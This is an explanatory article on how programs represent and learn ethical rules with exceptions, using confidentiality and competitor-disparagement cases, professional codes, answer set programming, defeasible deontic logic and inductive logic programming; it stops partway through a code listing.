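# Learning ethical rules with exceptions from example cases: confidentiality and professional conduct

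## What is an ethical rule with exceptions, and why learn it from cases?

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with programs meant to follow moral norms or judge whether people have followed them. Some researchers start with a general moral theory and write it into the program. Others start with cases. A person describes situations and labels the conduct in each as ethical or unethical, and the program has to find a general rule that accounts for the labels. Most of the rules studied are ordinary rules of professional conduct, such as "do not pass on a client's information" or "do not disparage a competitor". Almost everyone accepts these rules but thinks they have exceptions. A program that learned only the prohibition would label a doctor's conduct unethical even if the doctor broke a confidence to save a life.

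### Two scenarios and the terms for them

In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi describe a program that checks whether customer service staff follow their company's code of ethics. They eventually want to build an ethical chatbot for the same work. In one of their scenarios, an employee gives a client information about another client without checking that the recipient is authorised to receive it. Dyoub and colleagues judge this unethical because it breaches confidentiality, which they consider critical with sensitive products, such as those for patients in a serious medical condition.

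Their competitor scenario is less obvious. A customer wants to buy a product and asks about a similar, slightly cheaper one from another company. To keep the sale, the employee answers that the other company uses substandard materials. They stipulate that this is true but still judge the answer unethical. They reason that staff should generally be truthful with customers, but that speaking badly of competitors is unprofessional. Many readers will disagree, and some written codes would be more permissive.

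A *case* is a described scenario together with a judgement on it, called the *label*. A human teacher attaches the label, and both scenarios above are labelled "unethical". *Features* are facts about a case that a rule may mention: that the recipient is another client, that the employee did not check for authorisation, that the remark concerns a competitor, that the remark is true. Choosing them takes much of the effort. The colour of the employee's shirt is left out because it is irrelevant. The truth of the remark is included because it seems relevant, although the salesperson's conduct is still labelled unethical.

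A *defeasible rule* is a rule that allows exceptions, such as "Giving one client's details to another is unethical." Its *default* is the conclusion it yields when no exception is known to apply, here "unethical". An *exception* is a condition under which this conclusion no longer follows, such as the first client's consent. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. If the client consented only because the employee lied about who would see the details, the consent doesn't count and the default applies again.

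The default applies unless an exception is known to apply. In the confidentiality scenario, the employee never checked whether the recipient was authorised, so the default applies even though nobody established that the recipient lacked authorisation. "The recipient has no authorisation" is different from "nobody can show that the recipient has authorisation", and a program needs separate notation for the two.

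Defeasible rules also differ from statistical rules of thumb. "Most disclosures are wrong" does not settle whether a particular disclosure is wrong, whereas a defeasible rule gives a definite answer on the known facts, though a new fact may change it. In ordinary deductive logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but in non-monotonic logics it can. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) recommend non-monotonic logics in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* because they take it as generally accepted that ethical rules are default rules, which allow exceptions. Not every philosopher would agree. W. D. Ross wrote of duties that outweigh one another, and particularists doubt that morality rests on general rules at all.

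### Where confidentiality gives way

Professional codes are a good place to see the exceptions because professions have had to write them down. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which individual states adopt with changes. Under its *Rule 1.6*, as it stood in October 2024, a lawyer "shall not reveal information relating to the representation of a client". According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*, this covers even information that is already generally known.

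The prohibition lapses if the client gives informed consent, or if the client's instructions imply permission because the lawyer could not do the job otherwise. After that come seven listed exceptions. A lawyer may reveal information:

- to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm";
- to prevent the client from committing a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to do substantial financial injury, where the client uses the lawyer's services for it;
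- to prevent, reduce or repair the financial injury from such a crime or fraud;
- to get legal advice about the lawyer's own compliance with the rules;
- to press or defend the lawyer's own side in a dispute over the representation;
- to comply with other law or a court order;
- to detect conflicts of interest when a lawyer changes jobs or a firm changes hands.

Several of these exceptions have their own conditions. The two financial exceptions apply only if the client used the lawyer's services, so a lawyer who merely hears about an unrelated fraud cannot rely on them. The exception for conflicts of interest does not apply if the disclosure would compromise the attorney-client privilege or otherwise prejudice the client. All seven allow disclosure only "to the extent the lawyer reasonably believes necessary", so a lawyer who could prevent a death by passing on an address may not hand over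 the whole file. A label of "ethical" or "unethical" captures this limit only if the features also record how much the lawyer disclosed and how much was needed to prevent the harm.

These exceptions permit the lawyer to speak but don't require it, so a lawyer who stays silent while someone dies has not broken this rule. Under the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, however, the lawyer "is required to reveal" what is needed to prevent death or substantial bodily harm. The first exception in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 240 1.6* permits a lawyer to reveal information to prevent the client from committing a crime, regardless of how serious the crime is. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.6* protects "confidences", which fall under the attorney-client privilege, and "secrets", which are other things learned in the professional relationship that the client has asked the lawyer to keep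 or whose disclosure would probably embarrass or harm the client. Unlike the American Bar Association's rule, it does not cover a harmless fact that the client never asked anyone to keep quiet.

The exceptions also change over time. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations* describes a change to the exception for loss of life, which used to require that the death or injury be imminent. FindLaw gives the example of a company that has dumped plutonium and will do nothing about it. The plutonium will reach the groundwater and harm people, but possibly not for years, so under the old wording the company's lawyer had to keep quiet. The Bar Association then dropped the imminence requirement, which brought the same case under the exception.

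The best-known exception to confidentiality for psychotherapists comes from a court case. In 1969 a patient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the staff could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned her or her parents, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this may mean breaking confidentiality to warn the victim or tell the police, or taking some other step.

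In his *Tarasoff* dissent, Justice Clark argued that patients who expect their therapists to report them will not speak openly, or will not come at all, so an exception meant to prevent violence might increase it. The comment to Minnesota's version of the lawyers' rule, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*, also states that a strict rule usually serves the public interest best, but it supports an exception because life and physical integrity have "overriding value".

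Engineers also have a rule of confidentiality. The July 2019 revision of the *Code of Ethics for Engineers* from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a professional body in the United States, requires engineers to get the client's or employer's agreement before they reveal facts or data, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". Human readers hardly notice the difficulty here, which is that they have to search the rest of the code to find what the exception covers. For example, two clauses earlier, the code requires engineers to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" if someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property.

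A later clause creates a conflict. It repeats the ban for confidential information about a client's business affairs or technical processes, but the only exception it allows is consent. Read literally, the code both requires an engineer to report a dangerous process to the authorities and forbids it. Engineers presumably don't read it that way, because the first canon makes public safety "paramount", but a program would need that priority stated explicitly.

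### What one may say about a competitor

The same code forbids engineers from trying to injure the reputation, prospects or practice of other engineers "maliciously or falsely", and from seeking work by criticising them untruthfully. Because of the "or", a true remark made out of malice is still a breach. An engineer who believes that a colleague is guilty of unethical or illegal practice should take the matter to the proper authority. Private remarks count as much as public ones, because the society at one point struck the words "in public" from the clause, according to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*. As an exception, engineers in sales may compare the products they represent with those of other suppliers.

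Suppose the salesperson in the competitor scenario were a sales engineer. The remark is true and compares products, and the engineer makes it to win a sale, which people don't usually call malice. It would therefore probably be acceptable under the engineers' code, but Dyoub and colleagues label it unethical.

European law sets out when a business may compare itself with a competitor. The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006), which is still in force, covers advertising, defined as "a representation in any form" that a business makes to promote its goods or services. This definition seems broad enough to include a remark to one customer in a chat window. Advertising is comparative if it identifies a competitor or the competitor's goods, explicitly or by implication. Such a comparison is lawful if it meets all eight of the directive's conditions. Among other things, it must not mislead,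 it must compare goods that serve the same needs or purpose, it must objectively compare one or more "material, relevant, verifiable and representative features", and it must not "discredit or denigrate" the competitor's goods, activities or circumstances.

The remark "they use substandard materials" addresses a fair subject, since the directive lists composition among the characteristics of goods. A salesperson would be fairly safe saying that the rival's casing is two millimetres thinner, if they could produce the measurement. But "substandard" names no standard, and a customer can hardly verify it, so it sounds more like denigration than comparison. A remark must be true, but truth alone does not make it acceptable. Under the directive, when nobody knows whether a factual claim is true, a court may require the trader to prove it and may treat it as inaccurate if the trader does not. This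 is a default in the sense defined above, with the burden on the person who made the remark.

Even this permission has exceptions. Member states may restrict or ban comparisons in advertising for professional services, so a comparison that a shop assistant is allowed to make may be forbidden to a member of a regulated profession in the same country.

The salesperson's sentence is thus unethical according to the authors' label and probably acceptable under the engineers' code, while under the European directive its acceptability depends on wording and proof. A program that learns from labels learns the norm of whoever assigned them. If the labels come from a company that wants its staff never to speak ill of rivals, the program will learn that company's policy, which is stricter than the law. This may be what the company wants, but it would be a mistake to call that policy *the* ethical rule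 about competitors.

### Why a code alone does not decide the case

It is hard to translate a code of conduct into logic so that a program can deduce verdicts without learning from cases. The code that Dyoub and colleagues work with shows why. Under its confidentiality clause, staff share a customer's identity and information only on a "need-to-know" basis, with those responsible for resolving the customer's concern. That seems to settle the confidentiality scenario as it stands, since another client is not normally responsible for resolving the concern, but small changes make the answer less clear. The other client may be the first one's carer, ringing to correct a wrong delivery. A technician may need the customer's address but not the diagnosis that explains the order. Somebody still has to judge who needs to know what, because the clause does not specify this for each case.

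The limits of the word "professional" are even less clear. It appears in the company's promise that correspondence will be "easy to understand, professional and accurate", and none of the quoted clauses mentions competitors. The paper's verdict on the salesperson relies on the idea that such talk is unprofessional. Someone else could use the same word to reach the opposite verdict, arguing that a professional tells the truth to a customer who asks about poor materials. Lawyers and philosophers call such terms open-textured, because they clearly apply to some cases but their meaning does not fix in advance where they stop applying.

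Wording that looks more exact does not remove the problem. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion 17-01* (2017) concerns a lawyer whose client was addicted to heroin and opioids, was visibly impaired in court and could not stop using. The question was whether the lawyer had to tell the judge in order to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The association sensibly answered that this is a factual issue, but that left the lawyer to resolve it. The exception does not specify how likely an overdose must be to count as "reasonably certain".

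Each of these examples lacks rules that explain how the abstract principle applies to the particular case. Dyoub and colleagues call these intermediate rules. An example would be "A carer with written authority counts as someone who needs to know." There are two usual proposals for obtaining such rules.

### Experts write the rules, or a program learns them

The older proposal is that experts draft the rules, as they already do routinely. The papers attached to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for its committee on lawyers' conduct include an example, which concerns the phrase "generally known". Under the model rules, a lawyer may not use information about a former client to that client's disadvantage unless it has become generally known, but the rules never define the term. The American Bar Association's ethics committee gave guidance in a formal opinion in 2017. Nine years later,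 a resolution proposed adding a definition to the official comment. Information would count as generally known if it was widely recognised by the public in the relevant geographic area or in the former client's industry, profession or trade. Its presence in court records or a public library would not be enough by itself. Even when information was generally known, the lawyer could only use it, not disclose it.

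The definition is a real improvement, because a lawyer who finds a former client's old lawsuit in a court archive would now know that its presence there is not enough to settle the question. But the definition also contains open-textured terms, such as "widely" and "relevant", that someone will have to interpret.

The other item was a draft rule for volunteer lawyers at free legal clinics. The subcommittee drafting it wanted certain duties to apply only if the lawyer creates a "client file". At the April 2026 meeting, members asked what a client file is, now that it may consist of emails, scans and notes in several places. They considered four alternative wordings, including one that would avoid what the minutes call "metaphysical questions about what constitutes a file", but did not vote. In July the subcommittee brought back its draft for the third time that year. New kinds of cases also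 keep arising. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes changes to the confidentiality rule, and Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reports that the drafters raised the threshold for a violation after the first round of public comment.

The newer proposal is to have a program learn the intermediate rules from judged cases. Dyoub and colleagues argue for it on the ground that experts cannot write rules for all possible situations. They surely cannot, but learned rules will not cover all possible situations either. A better argument is that labelling cases may take less effort than writing definitions. People who could not agree on a definition of "need to know" may agree quickly that a particular employee, on particular facts, should have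 kept quiet. If so, a program that turns such labels into definitions would be useful. Dyoub and colleagues do not measure whether labelling is easier. It seems plausible for a customer service desk, but less so for the addicted client in Illinois, where the label was what the lawyer was asking for.

Professions already collect material of this kind. For example, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on particular cases under the NSPE code. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. A learner that treats old and new cases alike may therefore learn a rule that the profession has given up.

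The two proposals can be combined. Dyoub and colleagues would write the clear parts of a code into the program by hand and use learning only where intermediate rules are missing. In their 2020 paper, they add that explicit rules should come from competent judges or ethicists, or that a program may generate rules which ethicists should then approve by consensus. Ethicists can review what a program has learned only if they can read it, which is a large part of the case for a method that outputs rules rather than numerical weights.

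That method is *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. It starts from *background knowledge* B, which consists of facts and rules that the learner has before it sees any labels: who told whom what, who had authorisation, who counts as a client. It also receives positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. "Positive" is not a term of praise. It means an instance of the concept that the program is learning, so if the concept is "unethical", the employee who passed on a client's details is a positive example and a colleague who did so with authorisation is a negative one. The task is to find a *hypothesis* H, a set of rules, such that

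B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Put in words, the background and the new rules together must yield the label "unethical" for every case that the teacher marked so, and for none of the others.

If the confidentiality scenario is the only example, the hypothesis "telling one client about another is unethical" satisfies the definition. The learner has to narrow it only once there is a negative example, here the colleague whose recipient had authorisation. The hypothesis implies that this disclosure was unethical too, which contradicts the teacher, so the learner might limit the rule to disclosures without authorisation. Even then, more than one hypothesis satisfies the definition. One that merely lists the unethical cases fits them perfectly but doesn't help with the next case, which is why ILP systems commonly prefer shorter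 rules. Researchers also restrict the vocabulary that a hypothesis may use, to keep the search manageable. If they leave out authorisation, no hypothesis can mention it, and the program cannot find the rule the teacher had in mind.

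## How is a rule with exceptions written so that a program can apply it?

The rule "disclosing client information is wrong, unless the client consents or the disclosure averts serious danger" has a default and two exceptions. Writing these as separate statements in ordinary deductive logic leads to a contradiction. The lecture slides *Answer Set Programming*, by Saffidine and Schwering, illustrate this with the statements "no car may enter" and "an authorised car may enter". The first statement covers all cars, so it implies that an authorised car may not enter. The second implies that an authorised car may enter, but the first still applies.

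Someone could instead write the exceptions into the rule's condition: "A disclosure of client information is wrong if the client did not consent and the disclosure averts no serious danger." This is consistent, but a program can apply it only after someone has established that there was no consent and no serious danger to avert, and usually nobody has recorded either fact. The program needs to assume that no exception applies, and to drop that assumption when new facts show that one does.

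### Default logic

Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, was an early way to do this. A default has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, write it as a fraction, with an M before each justification to mean "it is consistent to believe". The confidentiality rule then looks like this, where X is a disclosure and ¬ means "not":

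```
client_info(X) : M ¬consent(X), M ¬averts_danger(X)
---------------------------------------------------
                     wrong(X)
```

The program must establish the prerequisite, that X discloses client information. It doesn't have to establish the justifications, which only have to be consistent with its other facts and conclusions. Suppose the program's only information about a disclosure d1 is that it passed on a client's address. Nothing contradicts "the client did not consent" or "this averted no danger", so the program concludes that d1 was wrong. If someone then adds the fact that the client consented, this contradicts the first justification and the default no longer applies. The program no longer concludes that d1 was wrong, but it doesn't conclude that d1 was right either.

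### Answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic programming language that Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner (2016), in *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, describe as a simpler variant of default logic. Wang and Gupta's translation keeps the prerequisite and turns each "M ¬p" into "not p", which Nebel and colleagues read as "it cannot be shown that p". This is default negation. Programmers often gather the exceptions under a separate predicate, `ab`, for "abnormal":

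```
wrong(X) :- client_info(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- consent(X).
ab(X) :- averts_danger(X).
client_info(d1).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line means that a disclosure is wrong if it contains client information and the program cannot show that it is abnormal. The next two lines list what makes a disclosure abnormal, and the last line is a fact about the case.

The solutions of such a program are its answer sets. To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, we first delete every rule with a condition "not p" where p is in the set. We then remove the remaining "not" conditions, which the set satisfies, and derive everything that follows from the facts and the shortened rules. The set is an answer set if it contains exactly the statements we derived.

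For the program above, only the set {client_info(d1), wrong(d1)} passes the test. It does not contain ab(d1), so the first rule shortens to "d1 is wrong if it contains client information". The facts and this shortened rule produce the same two statements that are in the set.

If we add the line `consent(d1).`, the second rule yields ab(d1), so any answer set must contain ab(d1). To test the set {client_info(d1), consent(d1), ab(d1)}, we remove the first rule because ab(d1) is in the set. The remaining rules yield exactly these three statements, so the set is an answer set. It is now the only one, and it does not contain wrong(d1), so adding the consent fact has withdrawn that conclusion.

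Exceptions to exceptions work the same way. If consent doesn't count when the employee obtained it by lying, the second line becomes two:

```
ab(X) :- consent(X), not ab_consent(X).
ab_consent(X) :- deceived(X).
```

Wang and Gupta use this pattern because their software learns such rules from data, exceptions included, which is the subject of a later section.

### A caller with no record

ASP also has strong negation, written with a minus sign, which means that a statement is known to be false. The difference matters as soon as the records have gaps. Suppose a man rings customer service, says he looks after one of the clients, and asks when her medication will arrive. The records don't list him as authorised, and they don't bar him either. There are two ways to write the rule:

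```
wrong(X) :- recipient(X,C), not authorised(C).
wrong(X) :- recipient(X,C), -authorised(C).
```

Under the first line, telling him is wrong because the program cannot show that he is authorised. Under the second, telling him is wrong only if the program can show that he is unauthorised. It cannot show that either, so it does not rule out telling him. Both lines are fair readings of "do not tell unauthorised people", but they give different results on the same facts.

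A programmer who picks between these lines is deciding who risks harm when records are missing. The first line may leave the woman without medication if the man really is her carer, while the second tells him when somebody will be at her door, even if he is a violent former husband. The first seems clearly better for medical products, and it agrees with Dyoub and colleagues' label for the confidentiality scenario, but it would be absurd for a question about opening hours.

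With both kinds of negation, a program can also recognise that it doesn't know:

```
check_first(C) :- caller(C), not authorised(C), not -authorised(C).
```

This line tells the employee to check whenever the records settle the matter neither way, which is what a sensible person would do anyway.

The exceptions involve the same choice, but it is easier to miss there. When the facts don't mention consent, the program for d1 assumes there was none, which is probably right. It also assumes there was no danger when the facts don't mention any. Someone who thinks therapists should take threats seriously until they have grounds not to could write `ab(X) :- threat(X), not -serious(X).` This rule treats a threat as serious unless someone has established that it wasn't.

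### Conflicting rules with a priority between them

Defeasible deontic logic lets rules conflict and then ranks them. "Deontic" means "to do with duties and permissions". In the version that Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use, [O] marks an obligation, [F] a prohibition and [P] a permission. If X is now a piece of information, the confidentiality rule becomes:

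```
r1: clientInfo(X) ⇒ [F] disclose(X)
r2: clientInfo(X), consent(X) ⇒ [P] disclose(X)
r3: clientInfo(X), avertsDanger(X) ⇒ [P] disclose(X)
r2 > r1,  r3 > r1
```

The last line is the superiority relation, under which r2 and r3 prevail over r1 when they conflict with it. To prove a conclusion, the program needs a rule for it whose conditions hold. For every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, the program must also either show that the rule's conditions do not hold or find a stronger rule that defeats it.

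Without consent or danger, only r1 applies, so the prohibition stands. When the client consents, r2 also applies and outranks r1, the only rule against the permission, so the proof of the prohibition fails and the proof of the permission succeeds. The program therefore concludes "permitted", whereas the ASP program only stopped concluding "wrong". Changing [P] to [O] in r3 turns the American Bar Association's permission to prevent a death into North Dakota's duty.

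Since r2 and r3 handle the exceptions, r1 doesn't need to mention them. Horner and colleagues found that language models sometimes include them anyway when translating legal text into the logic. The text was an Australian telecommunications code that restricts when a supplier may close a customer's complaint. In one translation, the prohibition listed the absence of every exception among its conditions. Horner and colleagues marked this as a mistake because the condition "there is a complaint" would have been enough.

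### Exceptions that oppose and exceptions that cancel

Consent and danger both allow disclosure, but for different reasons. When a patient tells a therapist that he means to kill someone, his words are still confidential, which is a reason to keep quiet, but the danger is a stronger reason to speak. Philosophers call this *rebutting*, because the exception supports the opposite conclusion. When a client agrees that an employee may pass on her address, the employee no longer has a reason to keep it from the recipient, but the client's agreement isn't in itself a reason to pass it on. This is *undercutting*, because the exception removes the support for the default without supporting the opposite conclusion.

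The difference affects how much one may disclose. In a rebutting case the original duty still has some force, so the therapist should reveal no more than the danger requires. The lawyers' rule follows this pattern. It limits how much a lawyer may reveal under the seven listed exceptions, but not when the client has given informed consent.

Defeasible logics have a kind of rule, called a *defeater*, that can block a conclusion but never establish one. If the defeater "consent(X) ⇝ [P] disclose(X)" replaces r2, the client's consent stops the program from proving the prohibition but doesn't prove a permission. The defeater doesn't need to outrank r1, because it blocks r1 unless r1 outranks it.

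The `ab` predicate in ASP also cancels the default without supporting the opposite, so it fits consent well. But it handles danger the same way, so a programmer who wants the program to record a duty to warn has to add a separate rule.

Defeaters can also cancel too much. Suppose a court has sealed some of the client's files and a second rule forbids disclosing them. The client's consent should lift the ordinary duty of confidentiality but not the court's order. ASP gives this result automatically, because `ab` appears only in the first rule and `wrong(X) :- sealed(X).` is unaffected. The defeater blocks every prohibition on disclosing the information, including the court's, unless someone ranks the court's rule above it.

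### "Unless" rules for care robots

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more conversational format for robots that look after people, called SLEEC rules (for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural"). Stakeholders start from a simple default, look for cases in which it would do harm, and add an "unless" clause for each. The main example is a robot that helps people dress. It should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. It then leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The first exception puts privacy above autonomy, and the second puts preventing psychological harm above privacy.

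Both kinds of exception occur in Townsend and colleagues' examples. "Undressed" is rebutting because it brings a contrary instruction. Another rule has the robot close the curtains when it dresses the user, unless they are on the third floor or above. That exception only cancels the default, so the robot may close the curtains or leave them open. They also include a confidentiality rule, which has the robot protect the user's sensitive information unless the user permits disclosure.

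Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules into classical logic. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" may seem to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, but one can add "and if she is in Rome she may attend remotely" without contradiction. They therefore take "A unless B" to mean only "if not B, then A". The words "in which case C" add "if B, then C". For a chain of exceptions, each clause modifies the one before it, so the curtains rule becomes three statements:

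- if the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains;
- if the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain;
- if the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

This works for curtains because distress is an exception to the exception, but it fails for confidentiality. "Do not disclose, unless the client consents, in which case you may, unless disclosure averts serious danger, in which case you may" sounds fine in English. But under the translation, the danger counts only if the client has already consented, so a therapist whose patient hasn't consented must keep quiet about a planned murder. The two exceptions are independent, so they belong in a single clause joined by "or".

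*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem in a rule for a rehabilitation robot. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks how the patient is, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues want the last check to come only after encouragement, to avoid needless interruptions. But on the chained reading, where each exception is checked only if the one before it applies, the robot shows the next exercise to a patient who has finished every repetition and is in pain. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming, which is probably wise,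 but the robot could still miss moderate pain. If the last true condition determined the action regardless of the earlier ones, the robot would alert the nurse.

The way a rule expresses negation also affects what the robot does when information is missing. In Troquard and colleagues' classical version, the robot must be told whether the user is dressed. If its camera fails and it also has no information about her distress, no definite instruction follows. Their ASP version uses a predicate for "dressed" with default negation, so a user whose state is unknown counts as undressed and the curtains stay closed. If they had used a predicate for "undressed", the word in the English rule, the robot would open the curtains when that information was missing.

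### Exceptions by degree

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) object that "dressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree. They replace "unless" with a chain of if-then-else statements and use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

For clothing, the user scores each kind of garment and sets a threshold for being dressed. In one example, a dress scores 1, a T-shirt or similar top 0.4, and trousers or a skirt 0.5, with a threshold of 0.8. The scores of different kinds of garment add up, so a person in a T-shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed. In another example, a hat scores 0.11 and one sock 0.12, so a person wearing only those does not count as dressed.

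Distress takes more work. The robot uses the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and each belongs to some degree to levels such as "medium" or "high". A table of rules assigns a distress level to each combination, with a typical value Dᵢ of 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. A rule's weight wᵢ is the lowest of the four degrees to which the readings fit its conditions. The distress score is the weighted average:

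D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the paper's example, the score is 0.635. The paper omits the arithmetic, but one "medium" rule with weight 0.55 and one "high" rule with weight 0.45 would produce that score. Since 0.635 is above the threshold of 0.6, the robot treats an undressed user as highly distressed and opens the curtains.

The program reasons in degrees, but its action is still all-or-nothing, so the curtains open at 0.61 and stay closed at 0.59. The thresholds and the table replace the word "highly", and somebody has to choose them. Numbers may make that choice easier to inspect, but they can also look more exact than they are. For example, a user with a fever and a racing heart may not be upset about the curtains. A fuzzy version of "serious danger" would not have helped the Illinois lawyer with the addicted client much, because someone would still have had to set the threshold.

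### Readability, new exceptions and clashes

"Unless" rules are the easiest to read, and nurses or lawyers can draft them without learning formal logic. But as the confidentiality example shows, people may read a chain of exceptions differently from the program. Rules in defeasible deontic logic can follow a legal text provision by provision, though a reader must also keep track of the priorities. ASP programs are compact, but a reader must look up every `ab` clause to know what "not abnormal" covers. Writing rules in any of these forms is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of legal text a day.

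To add an exception in ASP, one writes another `ab` clause and leaves the default unchanged. Defeasible deontic logic needs a new rule and usually a new priority. Default logic as written above needs a new justification in the default itself, although the `ab` device works there too. In an "unless" rule, an exception that qualifies the last one goes in a new clause at the end, while any other exception requires editing an existing clause. De Sanctis and colleagues' system can add and remove rules while the robot is running.

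The formats differ most when exceptions clash. Consent and danger never do, since both favour disclosure. But suppose that telling the police what is in a file would avert serious danger, and a court has sealed the file. In ASP one could write each rule so that it applies unless the other does:

```
required(X) :- averts_danger(X), not forbidden(X).
forbidden(X) :- sealed(X), not required(X).
```

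This program has two answer sets, one in which disclosure is required and one in which it is forbidden. *Partial Interpretations*, a manual page for the rule-learning system ILASP, uses the same pattern for a coin that lands on either heads or tails. That works for a coin toss, but an employee who gets a call from the police needs one answer. If the rules instead derive both a statement and its strong negation, the program has no answer set and gives no result, even for unrelated cases.

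Within a single "unless" rule, the order of the clauses determines which one prevails. Troquard and colleagues' encoding doesn't by itself prevent two separate rules from conflicting, because "must open" and "must not open" are separate statements that can both be true. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a way to catch some of these conflicts before deploying the robot, by checking for rules that it could never follow without breaking another.

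In defeasible deontic logic, if nobody has ranked the danger rule against the court's rule, each blocks the other and the program proves neither rule's conclusion. This is a reasonable response to an open question, provided the program then refers the case to a person. If the surrounding software allows whatever the logic has not forbidden, the sealed file goes to the police by default. Ranking the rules would prevent that, but someone has to write the ranking or derive it from past decisions, as a later section describes.

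## How did a program learn confidentiality and competitor rules from a few scenarios?

People wrote every rule in the previous section by hand. Dyoub and colleagues instead tried to learn such rules from labeled customer service scenarios, using XHAIL, an ILP system that can learn rules with default negation. They go through its steps for one scenario about a sales slogan, then report what it learned after they added the confidentiality and competitor scenarios.

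### The slogan scenario

In one scenario, a customer asks about a product, and the employee answers that it is environmentally friendly and that this gives it an advantage over the same product from other companies. Dyoub and colleagues label the answer unethical because the slogan is irrelevant to what the customer wants and uses a sensitive subject to make the sale. They count this as a breach of honesty, although nothing in the scenario indicates that the slogan is false.

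XHAIL receives this answer and four others. The others have placeholder names and no story behind them, only features and a label:

| Answer | Sensitive slogan | Relevant | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| environmentallyFriendly | yes | no | unethical |
| xxx | yes | no | unethical |
| yyy | yes | no | unethical |
| zzz | no | yes | not unethical |
| eee | no | yes | not unethical |

It also receives *mode declarations*, which list the predicates that a learned rule may use. Here the conclusion of a rule, called its *head*, must be that an answer is unethical. The conditions, which make up the *body*, may be that the answer is a sensitive slogan, that it is not one, that it is relevant, or that it is not relevant. "Not relevant" is a predicate with its own name, and a line of background knowledge connects it to default negation:

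```
not_relevant(X) :- answer(X), not relevant(X).
```

An answer therefore counts as not relevant whenever the program cannot show that it is relevant.

XHAIL starts with abduction, which means looking for assumptions that would explain an observation. Here it looks for statements of the form "this answer is unethical" that would explain the labels, and it finds them for the slogan, xxx and yyy. This step is trivial in this case because the labels already have that form.

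The next step is deduction. For each of the three unethical answers, the program collects every permitted condition that is true of it. For the slogan this gives:

```
unethical(environmentallyFriendly) :-
    sensitiveSlogan(environmentallyFriendly),
    not_relevant(environmentallyFriendly).
```

The program does the same for xxx and yyy and then replaces the names with a variable, V. All three rules turn out identical.

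These rules contain every condition that could matter, so the last step, induction, removes the ones that don't. XHAIL gives each condition a switch. When the switch is on, the condition has to hold for the rule to apply, and when it is off, the program ignores the condition. XHAIL then searches for the smallest set of switches that still gives every case its label. According to Dyoub and colleagues, it turned both on and produced this rule:

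```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

In English, the rule is that an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and is not relevant. The run took 1.671 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and loading took more than half of that time.

The rule is sensible, but a shorter one also fits. With both switches off, every answer would be unethical, which contradicts the labels of zzz and eee, but turning on either switch alone is enough. "Every sensitive slogan is unethical" gives all five cases the right label, and so does "every irrelevant answer is unethical". By its own criterion, XHAIL should have returned one of these. Dyoub and colleagues may have given it more cases than they print, or the printed derivation may contain a mistake.

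The shorter rules would be bad. The first would forbid an employee to say "yes" to a customer who asks whether a product is environmentally friendly, and the second would make a remark about the weather unethical. A teacher could exclude both rules by adding those two cases and labelling them ethical, but none of the five printed cases does this. The three unethical answers have identical features, and so do the other two, so the learner effectively has only two cases.

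### Three rules from one run

Dyoub and colleagues then gave XHAIL all three scenarios, each with some further examples that they leave out for lack of space. It learned the slogan rule again and two new ones. In the notation used so far, they print the new rules as follows:

```
unethical(giveinfo(V1,V2)) :-
    context(competitor(V2)), badinfo(V1), info(V1), company(V2).

unethical(tell(V2,infoabout(V2))) :-
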